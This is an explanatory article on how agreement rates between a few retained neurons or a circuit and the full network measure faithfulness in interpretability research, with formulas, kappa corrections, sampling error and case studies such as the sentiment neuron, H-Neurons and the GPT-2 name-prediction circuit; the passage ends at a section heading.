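# Agreement between a small set of neurons and the full model as a measure of faithfulness

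## What agreement measures and how it is calculated

A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, called neurons, whose settings come from training on examples. Interpretability researchers study how a trained network produces its outputs. They often claim that a few neurons, or a small group of connections, account for how the whole network does some task. One way to test such a claim is to run the small part by itself and count how often its answers match those of the whole network. The agreement rate is the share of answers that match.

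Counting agreements takes little compute and doesn't require correct labels. Researchers have used this measure since the 1990s under names such as fidelity and top-1 agreement. It is easy to misread, because two predictors that are both good at a task will agree most of the time even if they are unrelated. Even a rule that ignores its input can agree with a network on 95% of inputs.

### From neurons to answers

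A neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier units, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, neurons are the units inside blocks called MLP layers, before each layer's output projection mixes them together. Other blocks, made of attention heads, move information between positions in the text.

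The full model is the complete network, with nothing removed or replaced. For each input, it produces a score for every possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest score. For language models, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) fixes a list of candidate words for each prompt, takes the highest-scoring candidate as the model's answer, and settles ties by a fixed rule. A model can give a different answer to the same prompt if it has to choose between two names rather than from its whole vocabulary, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the candidates.

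Taking the top answer also discards the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to two options, and another assigns 0.51 and 0.49. These outputs are nearly identical, but they count as a disagreement. Two models that assign 0.99 and 0.51 to the same option count as a perfect match.

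A small set of neurons doesn't produce an answer by itself. To measure agreement, researchers have to build a reduced predictor, a procedure that turns the retained set (the neurons they keep) into an answer they can compare with the full model's. There are two common ways to build one, and they support different claims.

With a readout, the researcher runs the full model as usual, records the activations of the retained neurons and applies a threshold or a small classifier to them. For example, the rule might be to answer "yes" whenever one particular neuron's activation exceeds 0.3. The retained neurons receive all their normal inputs because the rest of the network is running, but the researcher's rule replaces the model's own computation after those neurons. High agreement therefore shows that the retained activations carry enough information to predict the model's answer, but the model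 may not use that information to produce its answer.

Ablation tests the retained set inside the original model. The researcher replaces the activations outside the set (with zero, an average, or values from another input), runs the model to the end and records its answer. A retained set run this way is called a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) explains that replacement values are necessary because the remaining components still need an input on every missing connection. In one of the paper's tasks, the prompt describes a war that began in 1973 and the model has to complete the year in which it ended. The researchers run the model on the same prompt with 1901 in place of 1973, then feed the resulting activations into every connection outside the circuit. The altered prompt has the same form but no longer rules out endings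 before 1973. The paper's components are attention heads and whole MLP layers, but the same procedure works for single neurons.

A neuron that encodes the answer without helping to produce it can score well in a readout and badly under ablation. Agreement rates from the two constructions are therefore not directly comparable, and to interpret a reported rate, readers need to know which construction produced it.

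### Two formulas over the same inputs

Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. Write m(x) for the full model's answer and r(x) for the reduced predictor's, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

accuracy of the full model: p = (1/n) Σ 1[m(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

accuracy of the reduced predictor: q = (1/n) Σ 1[r(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

agreement rate: A = (1/n) Σ 1[r(xᵢ) = m(xᵢ)]

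The label y does not occur in the last line. Anyone who can run both predictors can compute A, on text that nobody has labelled or on questions that have no correct answer. It also follows that a correct answer earns nothing in itself. Where the full model is wrong, the reduced predictor adds to A only by making the same mistake, and a retained set that corrects the model's errors gains accuracy and loses agreement. (Some researchers therefore report A separately for the inputs the model gets right and those it gets wrong.)

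Because A counts input by input, errors in opposite directions cannot cancel, as they can in an average of scores. A circuit can match the model's average preference for one answer over another while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that aggregate faithfulness can mask failures on individual inputs. The "equivalence" test of Shi and colleagues has a related gap. It checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. A circuit that scores higher than the model on half the inputs and lower on the other half meets that condition, even if the two give different answers on every input.

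### How far two accuracies already fix the agreement

Suppose a task has two possible answers, the full model has accuracy p and the reduced predictor has accuracy q. Let a be the share of inputs on which both are right. Then the model alone is right on p − a, the reduced predictor alone is right on q − a, and both are wrong on what remains, 1 − p − q + a. With only two answers, two wrong predictors must have given the same wrong answer. Agreement is therefore the sum of the both-right and both-wrong shares:

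A = a + (1 − p − q + a) = 1 − p − q + 2a

No share can be negative, so a is at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most the smaller of p and q. Putting those two extremes into the formula gives

|p + q − 1| ≤ A ≤ 1 − |p − q|

If the two predictors make their errors independently, a is pq and the agreement comes out at pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With three or more possible answers, the upper limit stays the same because two wrong predictors can still choose the same wrong answer. But they no longer have to, so the lower limit becomes max(0, p + q − 1). When p + q is below 1, the predictors can be right on entirely separate inputs and give different wrong answers everywhere else, so agreement can be zero.

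In this example, the full model and the retained set each answer 900 of the same 1,000 inputs correctly, and each input has two possible answers. The table shows four ways their errors could overlap.

| How the errors line up | Both right | Only model right | Only retained set right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Independent errors | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 82% |
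| Mostly shared errors | 875 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 95% |
| Identical errors | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

So equal accuracy is compatible with any agreement from 80% to 100%, and even 80% sounds respectable when reported alone. A retained set whose errors are unrelated to the full model's would still have 82% agreement with it.

The same arithmetic can produce a false ranking. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three separately trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model's higher agreement follows from its accuracy and does not show that it is a better copy of the strongest, because neither of the weaker models was trained to copy it.

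### Chance agreement and kappa

Chance agreement is the agreement one would expect from two predictors whose answers are unrelated apart from some stated factor. The standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the room above that level the observed agreement fills. With C for chance agreement,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 when the two always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses accuracy as the stated factor, so that C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and calls the resulting kappa error consistency. For the 95% row of the table, C is 0.82 and kappa is 0.13 / 0.18, or about 0.72.

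Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two accuracies are equal, kappa is the proportion of copied responses. For example, kappa would be 0.72 if the retained set copied the full model on 72% of inputs and was right or wrong at random on the other 28%, with the same 90% accuracy. Its agreement would be 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.82, or 95%.

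The score depends on the stated factor, even when the answers stay the same. Suppose the correct answers are half "yes" and half "no", and both predictors give each answer half the time. If the predictors shared only this mix of answers, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of inputs. With this baseline, the same 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

The choice between 0.72 and 0.90 depends on which alternative explanation for the agreement needs to be ruled out. The 50/50 baseline, which gives 0.90, corrects only for agreement from random guessing. The accuracy baseline, which gives 0.72, also corrects for the more likely possibility that two predictors agree because both are good at the task. Two unrelated predictors with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of inputs. The 50/50 baseline gives them a kappa of 0.64, while the accuracy baseline correctly gives them zero. For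 a claim that some neurons account for a model's behaviour on a task it does well, 0.72 is therefore the more appropriate figure.

The accuracy baseline is not always the safer one. Suppose a model outputs "yes" on 950 of 1,000 inputs. A constant predictor, which always answers "yes", agrees with the model 95% of the time but explains nothing. The answer-mix baseline puts chance agreement at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95%, so kappa is correctly zero. The accuracy baseline can fail badly. Suppose "yes" is correct on 900 of the inputs, and the model gets all of those right along with 50 of the other 100. The model's accuracy is then 95% and the constant predictor's is 90%, so chance agreement on the accuracy baseline is 86% and kappa is 0.64, even though the predictor ignores its input. It is therefore worth computing both baselines, as well as the plain agreement rate of the best constant answer.

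Error consistency has other weaknesses that follow from its formula. Klein and colleagues prove that it is zero whenever exactly one of the two predictors is always right, and undefined (zero divided by zero) when both are. It is therefore uninformative on a task that the full model never fails. Unequal accuracies also limit its maximum value. With accuracies of 95% and 75%, agreement cannot exceed 80% and chance agreement is 72.5%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.27 even if the weaker predictor shares all of the stronger one's errors. The accuracy baseline also requires labels, which the agreement rate and the answer-mix baseline do not.

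With k possible answers, the accuracy baseline depends on how errors are distributed among the wrong options. Goel and colleagues assume that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over them, so the chance level for two models with accuracies p and q becomes pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1). If both models are 90% accurate, this gives 81.3% for four options, compared with 82% for two. The correction is small at high accuracy and large at low accuracy, where most of the agreement has to come from shared errors. If one wrong option is more tempting than the rest, independent models will agree on it more often than the formula predicts.

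### Sampling error

An agreement rate measured on a finite set of inputs is an estimate. If the inputs are independent draws from the population of interest, its standard error is √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the agreement rate and n is the number of inputs. For 950 matches in 1,000, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. With 100 inputs and the same rate, the interval would be about three times as wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes many social-science papers for reporting rates of this kind without an interval, as if the true value were known.

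When there are no disagreements, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero, so a direct calculation works better. If the true disagreement rate is d, the probability of seeing no disagreements in n inputs is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for d gives an upper 95% bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Perfect agreement on 1,000 inputs is therefore compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 0.3%. The bound is 3% for 100 inputs and 8.9% for 32.

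Kappa is noisier than the agreement rate used to calculate it. In the worked example, dividing by 0.18 multiplies any error in that rate by more than five, so the interval around 0.72 runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.80 even if the 82% baseline is treated as exact. Because the baseline is also an estimate, Geirhos and colleagues warn against the textbook interval for kappa and simulate independent predictors instead. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws n inputs with replacement from the n available, recomputes kappa, repeats this many times and takes the central 95% of the results. In their simulations, the interval still spans about 0.2 at 400 trials. They conclude that many published differences between vision models on this measure are not statistically significant.

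None of these intervals covers inputs of a different kind. Interpretability tasks often generate prompts from a few sentence templates, and the choice of template can greatly change which circuit is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the important connections in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the task of choosing a verb that fits a singular or plural subject. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. Ten thousand prompts from one template would therefore give a very narrow interval around a number that might not hold for another template.

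Agreement also depends on how consistent the full model is with itself from run to run. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a decision model can get before its decisions change, describes work that counts only the changed answers in excess of those caused by a restart, a different batch or a different software engine. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which converts image classifiers to run on small devices, the versions that kept their accuracy still changed 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions, and redrawing the 256 images used to calibrate the conversion changed about as many. Ablation on fixed hardware should vary less, and running the full model twice is an easy way to check.

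### Matching outputs and matching computation

If agreement is near 100% on a large and varied sample, and every baseline scores far lower, then the reduced predictor reproduces the full model's outputs on similar inputs. This is faithfulness in outputs. Most claims about neurons rely on a stronger sense of faithfulness, which requires that the full model compute its answers through the retained neurons in the way the researcher describes.

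Similar outputs are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with the sorting procedures Quicksort and Mergesort, which go through different steps but always return the same sorted list. An observer who sees only the lists cannot tell the two apart, however many lists they see. The terms "faithfulness" and "fidelity" can obscure this distinction. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the formulas behind such terms, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) use both for how well an explanation captures the model's true decision process. But for explanations that produce their own predictions, the metrics they collect only compare the outputs of two functions.

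Ablation addresses the internal question more directly than a readout does, because the model's own remaining weights produce the answer. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, states the usual criterion that a circuit is faithful if one can ablate every connection outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Meeting this criterion shows that the circuit is sufficient under that particular ablation, but not that it is the only such circuit. In the same study, a circuit selected on prompts about gender stereotypes scored higher on a pronoun task than the circuit selected for that task.

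Shi and colleagues ran six published circuits through tests aimed at this problem. The two synthetic circuits, each built by hand into a model, passed every test. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, none matched its full model's performance in the equivalence test. For three of those four, the rest of the network still held task-relevant information after the circuit was removed, so other parts of the network could also contribute to the task. They also propose a less demanding comparison, against random circuits. This is useful alongside an agreement rate because if a random set of the same size agrees with the model just as often, the agreement rate doesn't distinguish the retained set from a random one.

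### Where the measure comes from

The agreement rate predates the current wave of interpretability research. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented Trepan, an algorithm for turning a trained network into a decision tree that a person could read. Trepan generates inputs, has the network classify them, and grows a tree that fits those classifications. The paper defines accuracy as the percentage of test examples that a predictor classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree's classification agrees with the network's. This fidelity is the agreement rate, with the tree as the reduced predictor.

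Craven and Shavlik's results show why raw agreement needs a baseline. On a heart-disease data set, the network was 84.5% accurate, the tree was 81.8% accurate, and they agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a set of DNA sequences called promoters, the accuracies were higher, at 90.6% and 87.6%, but agreement was lower, at 85.7%. If the network and tree made errors independently, they would agree on about 72% of the heart cases and 80.5% of the promoter cases, so kappa on the accuracy baseline is roughly 0.79 for heart disease and 0.27 for promoters. Craven and Shavlik described the trees as close approximations to their networks, which is generous for the promoters, where the tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network. They also noted that several earlier extraction methods assumed that a threshold unit, which is either on or off, could accurately stand in for each hidden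 neuron. Such a unit is effectively a readout.

The distinction next became important in distillation, in which a "student" network trains on the outputs of a "teacher". Stanton and colleagues measured average top-1 agreement, the same formula as A above, and found that students often fail to match their teachers even when the two have identical architectures and a perfect copy is possible. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a student that trained on more data agreed with its teacher more but was less accurate. Their control for misleading agreement, which also suits neurons, is to train another student from an unrelated teacher by the same procedure and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees just as often as the original student, the agreement comes from general competence.

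Later work on distillation has not settled how agreement relates to performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that student models that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no significant correlation between agreement and performance in language models, but it measured agreement by the overlap between generated texts instead of by whether the top answers matched.

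Engineers who compress language models to save memory ran into the same problem, because they usually checked only that accuracy had held up. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with their originals question by question. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flips cancelled out because wrong answers tend to have small margins, so they change more easily, and some change to the correct option. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compressing Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters to one 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the answers that had been right and 13.2% of those that had been wrong.

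Their flip count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. One minus the flip rate equals the agreement rate when a question has only two possible answers, since no such change can occur, but it overstates agreement when there are four. On MMLU, which has four options, including the wrong-to-wrong changes would have raised their count by 43%. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) traces the idea back to label loyalty, a 2021 measure for compressed versions of the language model BERT. Flips have since become a standard statistic in research on compressed models, and *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study that related flip rates to shifts in answer probabilities across 802 altered copies of 19 models.

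Error consistency came from the study of vision. Geirhos and colleagues used it to test whether image classifiers see as people do, which accuracy could not show. Classifiers of different designs made more similar errors than two people did, while on line drawings and on images with conflicting shape and texture, the overlap between classifiers' and people's errors was close to chance. Goel and colleagues adapted the measure to language models in 2025. They count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which error consistency does not, and they replace the comparison of top answers with the probability that two answers drawn from the models' output distributions would match. This deals with the 0.49-versus-0.51 problem, but a model compared with itself scores below 1 unless it is always certain, so the measure is better suited to comparing models than to testing whether a reduced predictor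 perfectly reproduces the full model. Their main finding was that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) follows this up with "false agreement", in which two models checking claims both accept the same false one.

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, November 2026) applies two of these ideas to a retained set of simulated fly neurons. It re-examines a published circuit of 148 neurons, out of 4,604, that is supposed to suffice for walking in a simulation built from the fly's wiring diagram. The neurons are models of biological neurons, not units trained on a task. The study measures adequacy and fidelity separately. Adequacy is pass or fail, depending on whether the motor neurons oscillate strongly enough to count as walking. Fidelity is a distance from the intact simulation in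 features such as frequency, amplitude and the relative timing of the motor neurons, with zero for a perfect match. The circuit passed on all 32 random draws of the simulation's parameters, and its fidelity distance was 0.414. Adding one more neuron left the pass rate unchanged and reduced the distance to 0.373.

The 148 neurons give the same pass-or-fail result as the full simulation on every draw. But the study includes only draws on which the full simulation passes, so a constant "pass" would agree just as often, and no kappa statistic can distinguish the two. The study's controls can distinguish them. Of the 148 neurons, 145 are the stimulated cell and the motor neurons, which every version has to keep. When Mahdavi and colleagues replaced the remaining three with three others chosen at random, the simulation passed on none of the 32 draws.

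## One neuron used as a classifier

The smallest possible retained set is one neuron, and the simplest readout is a threshold on its activation. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known example in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates a running summary, in this case of 4,096 units. The network was trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character), without sentiment labels.

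### The sentiment neuron

To see what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled reviews and recorded the values of its 4,096 units at the end of each one. They then fitted a logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and added an L1 penalty, which drives most of the weights to zero. The classifier worked well with very few labelled examples, which suggested that most units were irrelevant. When they inspected the weights, one unit stood out. On IMDB film reviews, its final values formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive.

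A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that the unit's value contains almost all the information the network retains about sentiment.

By the limits derived earlier, these accuracies put agreement between 85.2% (0.9288 + 0.9230 − 1) and 99.4% (1 − 0.0058), so the two classifiers could disagree on as many as one review in seven or as few as one in 170. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 86.3% of reviews. The true figure is probably much higher, because the larger classifier gives the sentiment neuron a large weight, but the accuracies don't establish that. The network itself predicts bytes and doesn't label reviews, so the comparison is between two readouts and includes no answer from the full model.

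Donnelly and Roegiest (2025), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, repeated the comparison and added a classifier that used every unit except the sentiment neuron. On IMDB, accuracy was 92.28% with all the units, 91.46% with the sentiment neuron alone, and 91.77% with the other 4,095 units. The last two classifiers share no units, yet each came within one point of the full classifier. On three sets of shorter texts, the neuron alone was about three points less accurate than the full classifier, while removing it lowered accuracy by less than one point on two sets and slightly raised it on the third.

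They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 units, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron. The comparison somewhat favors the larger groups, and a single unit that nearly matches 100 is still unusual. But the result shows that sentiment information isn't found only in that neuron.

### Single neurons and whole attention heads

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares single neurons with larger components in five recent language models. Each "neuron" is one dimension of an attention head's output, not an MLP unit. Some prompts contain a record with a website's domain name and IP address and ask the model to copy one of them. The readout has to distinguish these prompts from others that ask for the website's category, the meaning of "IP" or the answer to a sum.

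The researchers first looked for heads whose removal hurt copying more than it hurt the other tasks, which left between one and nine heads per model. They then ranked the neurons inside those heads in two ways. The causal ranking sets one neuron to zero throughout the prompt and measures the loss of probability for the first token of the correct answer:

effect = average of [log p(answer) − log p(answer with the neuron at zero)]

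The other ranking leaves the model alone. It sorts a neuron's activations into eight bins and measures how much the bin reduces uncertainty about the type of prompt:

information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) H(Y | b)

Here Y is the type of prompt, b is the bin and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three models the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads.

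Kadir and colleagues then trained one detector on the top neuron from the causal ranking and another on the full output of all the selected heads. The table gives each detector's accuracy and AUC. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | One neuron, accuracy | Whole heads, accuracy | One neuron, AUC | Random neuron in same head, mean AUC | One neuron on new data, AUC |
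|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.4% | 100.0% | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.4% | 100.0% | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 99.5% | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.422 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 86.6% | 99.9% | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.463 |

Because the whole-head detectors are almost always right, agreement between the two detectors adds almost no information beyond their accuracies. In Qwen3-8B, for example, their accuracies imply that agreement must be between 53.4% and 54.4%.

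Neurons picked at random from the same head had an average AUC of 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the model, so the realistic baseline for a readout is well above 0.5. In Qwen3-8B, the best neuron that the causal search found was no better than a typical random one, even though the head as a whole worked almost perfectly. In the other four models, the chosen neuron was clearly above the random average, but only by 1.4 to 2.5 standard deviations, because the random neurons varied a lot. Some other neurons in the same head would probably have done about as well.

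The new data came from CAIDA, an internet-measurement project. Kadir and colleagues tested the detectors, without retraining them, on 500 CAIDA records, mostly hostnames of internet providers and infrastructure, and on 500 trivia questions. The whole-head detectors kept an AUC of at least 0.971, while the single-neuron detectors fell below chance in three models. The Qwen3.5-9B single-neuron detector had an AUC of 0.285, so it scored the trivia question above the network record in more than 71% of pairs. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Reversing the detector's sign would help, but a researcher would need labels from the new data to know that.

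Kadir and colleagues suggest that a single neuron may track a narrow feature whose relation to the task changes between data sources, though they did not test this directly. The whole-head detectors had a weakness too, because in both Gemma models they flagged every retrieval question even when the prompt contained no record. They were therefore responding partly to the wording, which their near-perfect scores on the original prompts did not reveal.

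### What the readout learns to predict

The sentiment readout was trained to predict the correct label, and the network-record readouts were trained to predict the type of prompt. A high score shows how well a readout predicts its training target, and none of these readouts was trained to predict the full model's answer.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A readout fitted to the correct labels tests whether the neurons encode the right answer. If it predicts every label correctly, it agrees with the model on only 90% of questions, because it disagrees on the model's 100 errors. For a claim about agreement, the natural target is the model's own answers, since a readout fitted to them tests whether the neurons encode the answer the model will give. A readout that predicts all of these answers has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy.

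Researchers can also fit a readout to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. This readout outputs "right" or "wrong" instead of "yes" or "no", so its agreement with the model's answers can't be measured. Even a perfect one wouldn't show which answer the model gave. Because the model is right 90% of the time, a readout that always output "right" would be 90% accurate.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used this last target to look for neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. They put trivia questions to six language models, ten times per question. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. They then measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output at each token t:

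contribution of neuron j = ‖hₜ⁽ʲ⁾‖ / ‖hₜ‖

Here hₜ is the layer's output, hₜ⁽ʲ⁾ is the part that comes from neuron j, and the bars denote length. They averaged this over the tokens that state the answer, and separately over the rest of the response. They counted only answer tokens from false responses as positive examples, so that the classifier would not pick neurons that are active for any answer or throughout any response.

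The classifier was again a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. It was trained to minimise prediction error plus λ Σ|θⱼ|, where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons with a weight above zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. At most 0.35 in every thousand neurons were H-Neurons, and Gemma 3 4B had about 35 out of 348,160.

On new trivia answers, half of them false, classifiers using the H-Neurons were right 70.1% to 83.6% of the time, depending on the model. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons were right 56.1% to 68.4% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B the figures were 76.9% and 62.0%, so random neurons provided almost half of the improvement over guessing. The H-Neuron classifiers were also more accurate than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions in every model. On questions about invented things, they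 were more accurate in five models but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B, at 43.1% against 50.6%.

Later work supports the detection result more than the idea that these particular neurons are special. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for two 4-billion-parameter models and got an AUC of 0.811 on trivia with only nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B. But refitting the classifier on resampled training data often selected different neurons. The average overlap between two selections (the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in either) was between 0.45 and 0.69. Of the 22 neurons selected across three data sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. The L1 penalty makes this likely because it tends to keep one of several neurons with nearly the same signal, more or less arbitrarily, and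 drop the others.

The signal also depends on the subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers of this kind in six domains, including law, finance and computer code. The average AUC was 0.783 when they tested a classifier in the domain it was trained on and 0.563 when they tested it in a different domain. The data sets also differ in format, from open trivia questions to labelling the sentiment of financial news, so subject matter may not explain the whole drop. Gao and colleagues had tested transfer only between sets of factual questions, which are much more alike.

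### Resetting the threshold

When researchers keep only a subset of neurons, the results can depend heavily on whether they also keep the full network's threshold, as Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) show in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*. One of their networks has 30 hidden neurons and sorts synthetic signals into two classes. It adds up the 30 activations with equal weights, and the sign of the total decides the class. After training, half the neurons respond to a small region of the input, and the other half have weights that alternate in sign across it.

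Mele and colleagues selected subsets of neurons without using labels, by measuring how well each subset preserved the distinctions between the hidden layer's activation patterns. Under the original threshold of zero, every reduced network would have had an accuracy near 50%, with one class almost entirely misclassified. They therefore refitted only the output bias, which is equivalent to moving the threshold, and the reduced networks then worked. Subsets of 8 or 12 neurons chosen by their method did better than most random subsets of the same size given the same adjustment. With 22 of the 30 neurons kept, the choice of neurons made almost no difference.

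An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the alternating neurons add up to +4 on class A and +2 on class B, while the regional neurons add up to −2 and −4. The full network's totals are then +2 and −2, so a threshold of zero separates the classes. If a researcher keeps only the alternating neurons, the totals are +4 and +2, and the same threshold puts everything in class A. If the classes are equally common, accuracy and agreement with the full network both fall to 50%. Raising the threshold to 3 restores both to 100%.

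The retained neurons separate A from B, since applying the same number to every input can't create a separation. But the deleted neurons, which contributed −3 on average, helped put the full network's cut in the right place, and the new threshold now makes up for their absence. The retained neurons therefore carry enough information to reproduce the network's decisions, but they need the new threshold to do it. Replacing the deleted neurons' activations with their averages instead of zeros would also have supplied the missing −3, without any labels, so part of the failure comes from the way the researcher removed the neurons.

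If the claim is about agreement, it makes sense to fit the new threshold to the full network's answers, test it on separate inputs, and report the agreement rate with the old and new thresholds.

When researchers refit all the weights, it is harder to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the chosen neurons and how much from the refitting. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of BERT, an early language model. They counted each dimension of a layer's representation as a neuron. With all 9,984 neurons, accuracy was 96.04%. When they kept the classifier unchanged and zeroed all but the top 20% of neurons, accuracy fell to 90.16%. A new classifier trained on 4% of the neurons reached 95.86%.

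The choice of neurons mattered, because a random 20% of them gave only 28.45% accuracy with the unchanged classifier. But the new classifier could also learn a lot by itself. Durrani and colleagues tested this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training classifiers to predict those labels. Their figures imply an accuracy of about 82% on this task with all the neurons, and about 64% with the top 4%. A classifier with this many adjustable weights can partly succeed by recognising individual words, so its accuracy doesn't measure only how much grammar the neurons encode.

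### Prediction and causal use

The main limit of a readout is that it can succeed with neurons the model doesn't use, even with better controls and thresholds. Researchers usually test for this by changing a neuron's activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

The sentiment neuron does reasonably well on this test. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews, the reviews generally came out positive or negative to match. They give sample reviews but no measured success rate, and some of the negative reviews still contain praise. Still, the samples show that the network uses the neuron when it generates text. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion result is compatible with this because they removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and left the network intact. Their result shows that the sentiment information is also available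 in other neurons.

The evidence for H-Neurons is more mixed. Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers under pressure and comply with harmful requests, though the trend was not steady in every model. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, which is a broader claim than their classifier tested.

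Cavus and colleagues tested causation more directly on trivia. Gemma 3 4B answered 49.6% of questions correctly, and 47.2% after they silenced its nine H-Neurons. They regard this as confirmation of a causal role, because the drop is statistically significant and larger than the drop from silencing random neurons. But silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large, and their significance test compared the silenced model only with the intact one, not with the random control. Silencing neurons that cause false answers might also be expected to raise accuracy, not lower it. One possible reason it fell is that their scoring counts refusals as wrong, so a more cautious model would look less accurate. Doubling the H-Neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. These results give little sign that the neurons control errors,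 although they predict them fairly well.

Conversely, the neuron in Qwen3-8B whose removal damaged copying the most was a poor detector of copying prompts. A neuron's poor performance as a classifier is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Interventions can also mislead. If several neurons carry the same signal, silencing one may change nothing because the others compensate, even though the model normally uses all of them. The high correlations among H-Neurons and their neighbours make this plausible. Cavus and colleagues propose comparing the selected neurons with others that correlate strongly with them, but have not yet done so. A good test of a claim about agreement would be to change the retained neuron enough to flip the readout's prediction, and count how often the model's own answer also flips. Repeating this with random neurons, and then with the whole correlated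 group, would help distinguish a neuron the model doesn't use from one that other neurons can compensate for.

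## The GPT-2 name-prediction circuit and the model's errors

The retained set that researchers have studied most by ablation is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences with a name. After the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Each prompt mentions two people, repeats the giver's name and stops just before the receiver's, so the right answer is always the name that has occurred only once.

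### The 26 heads

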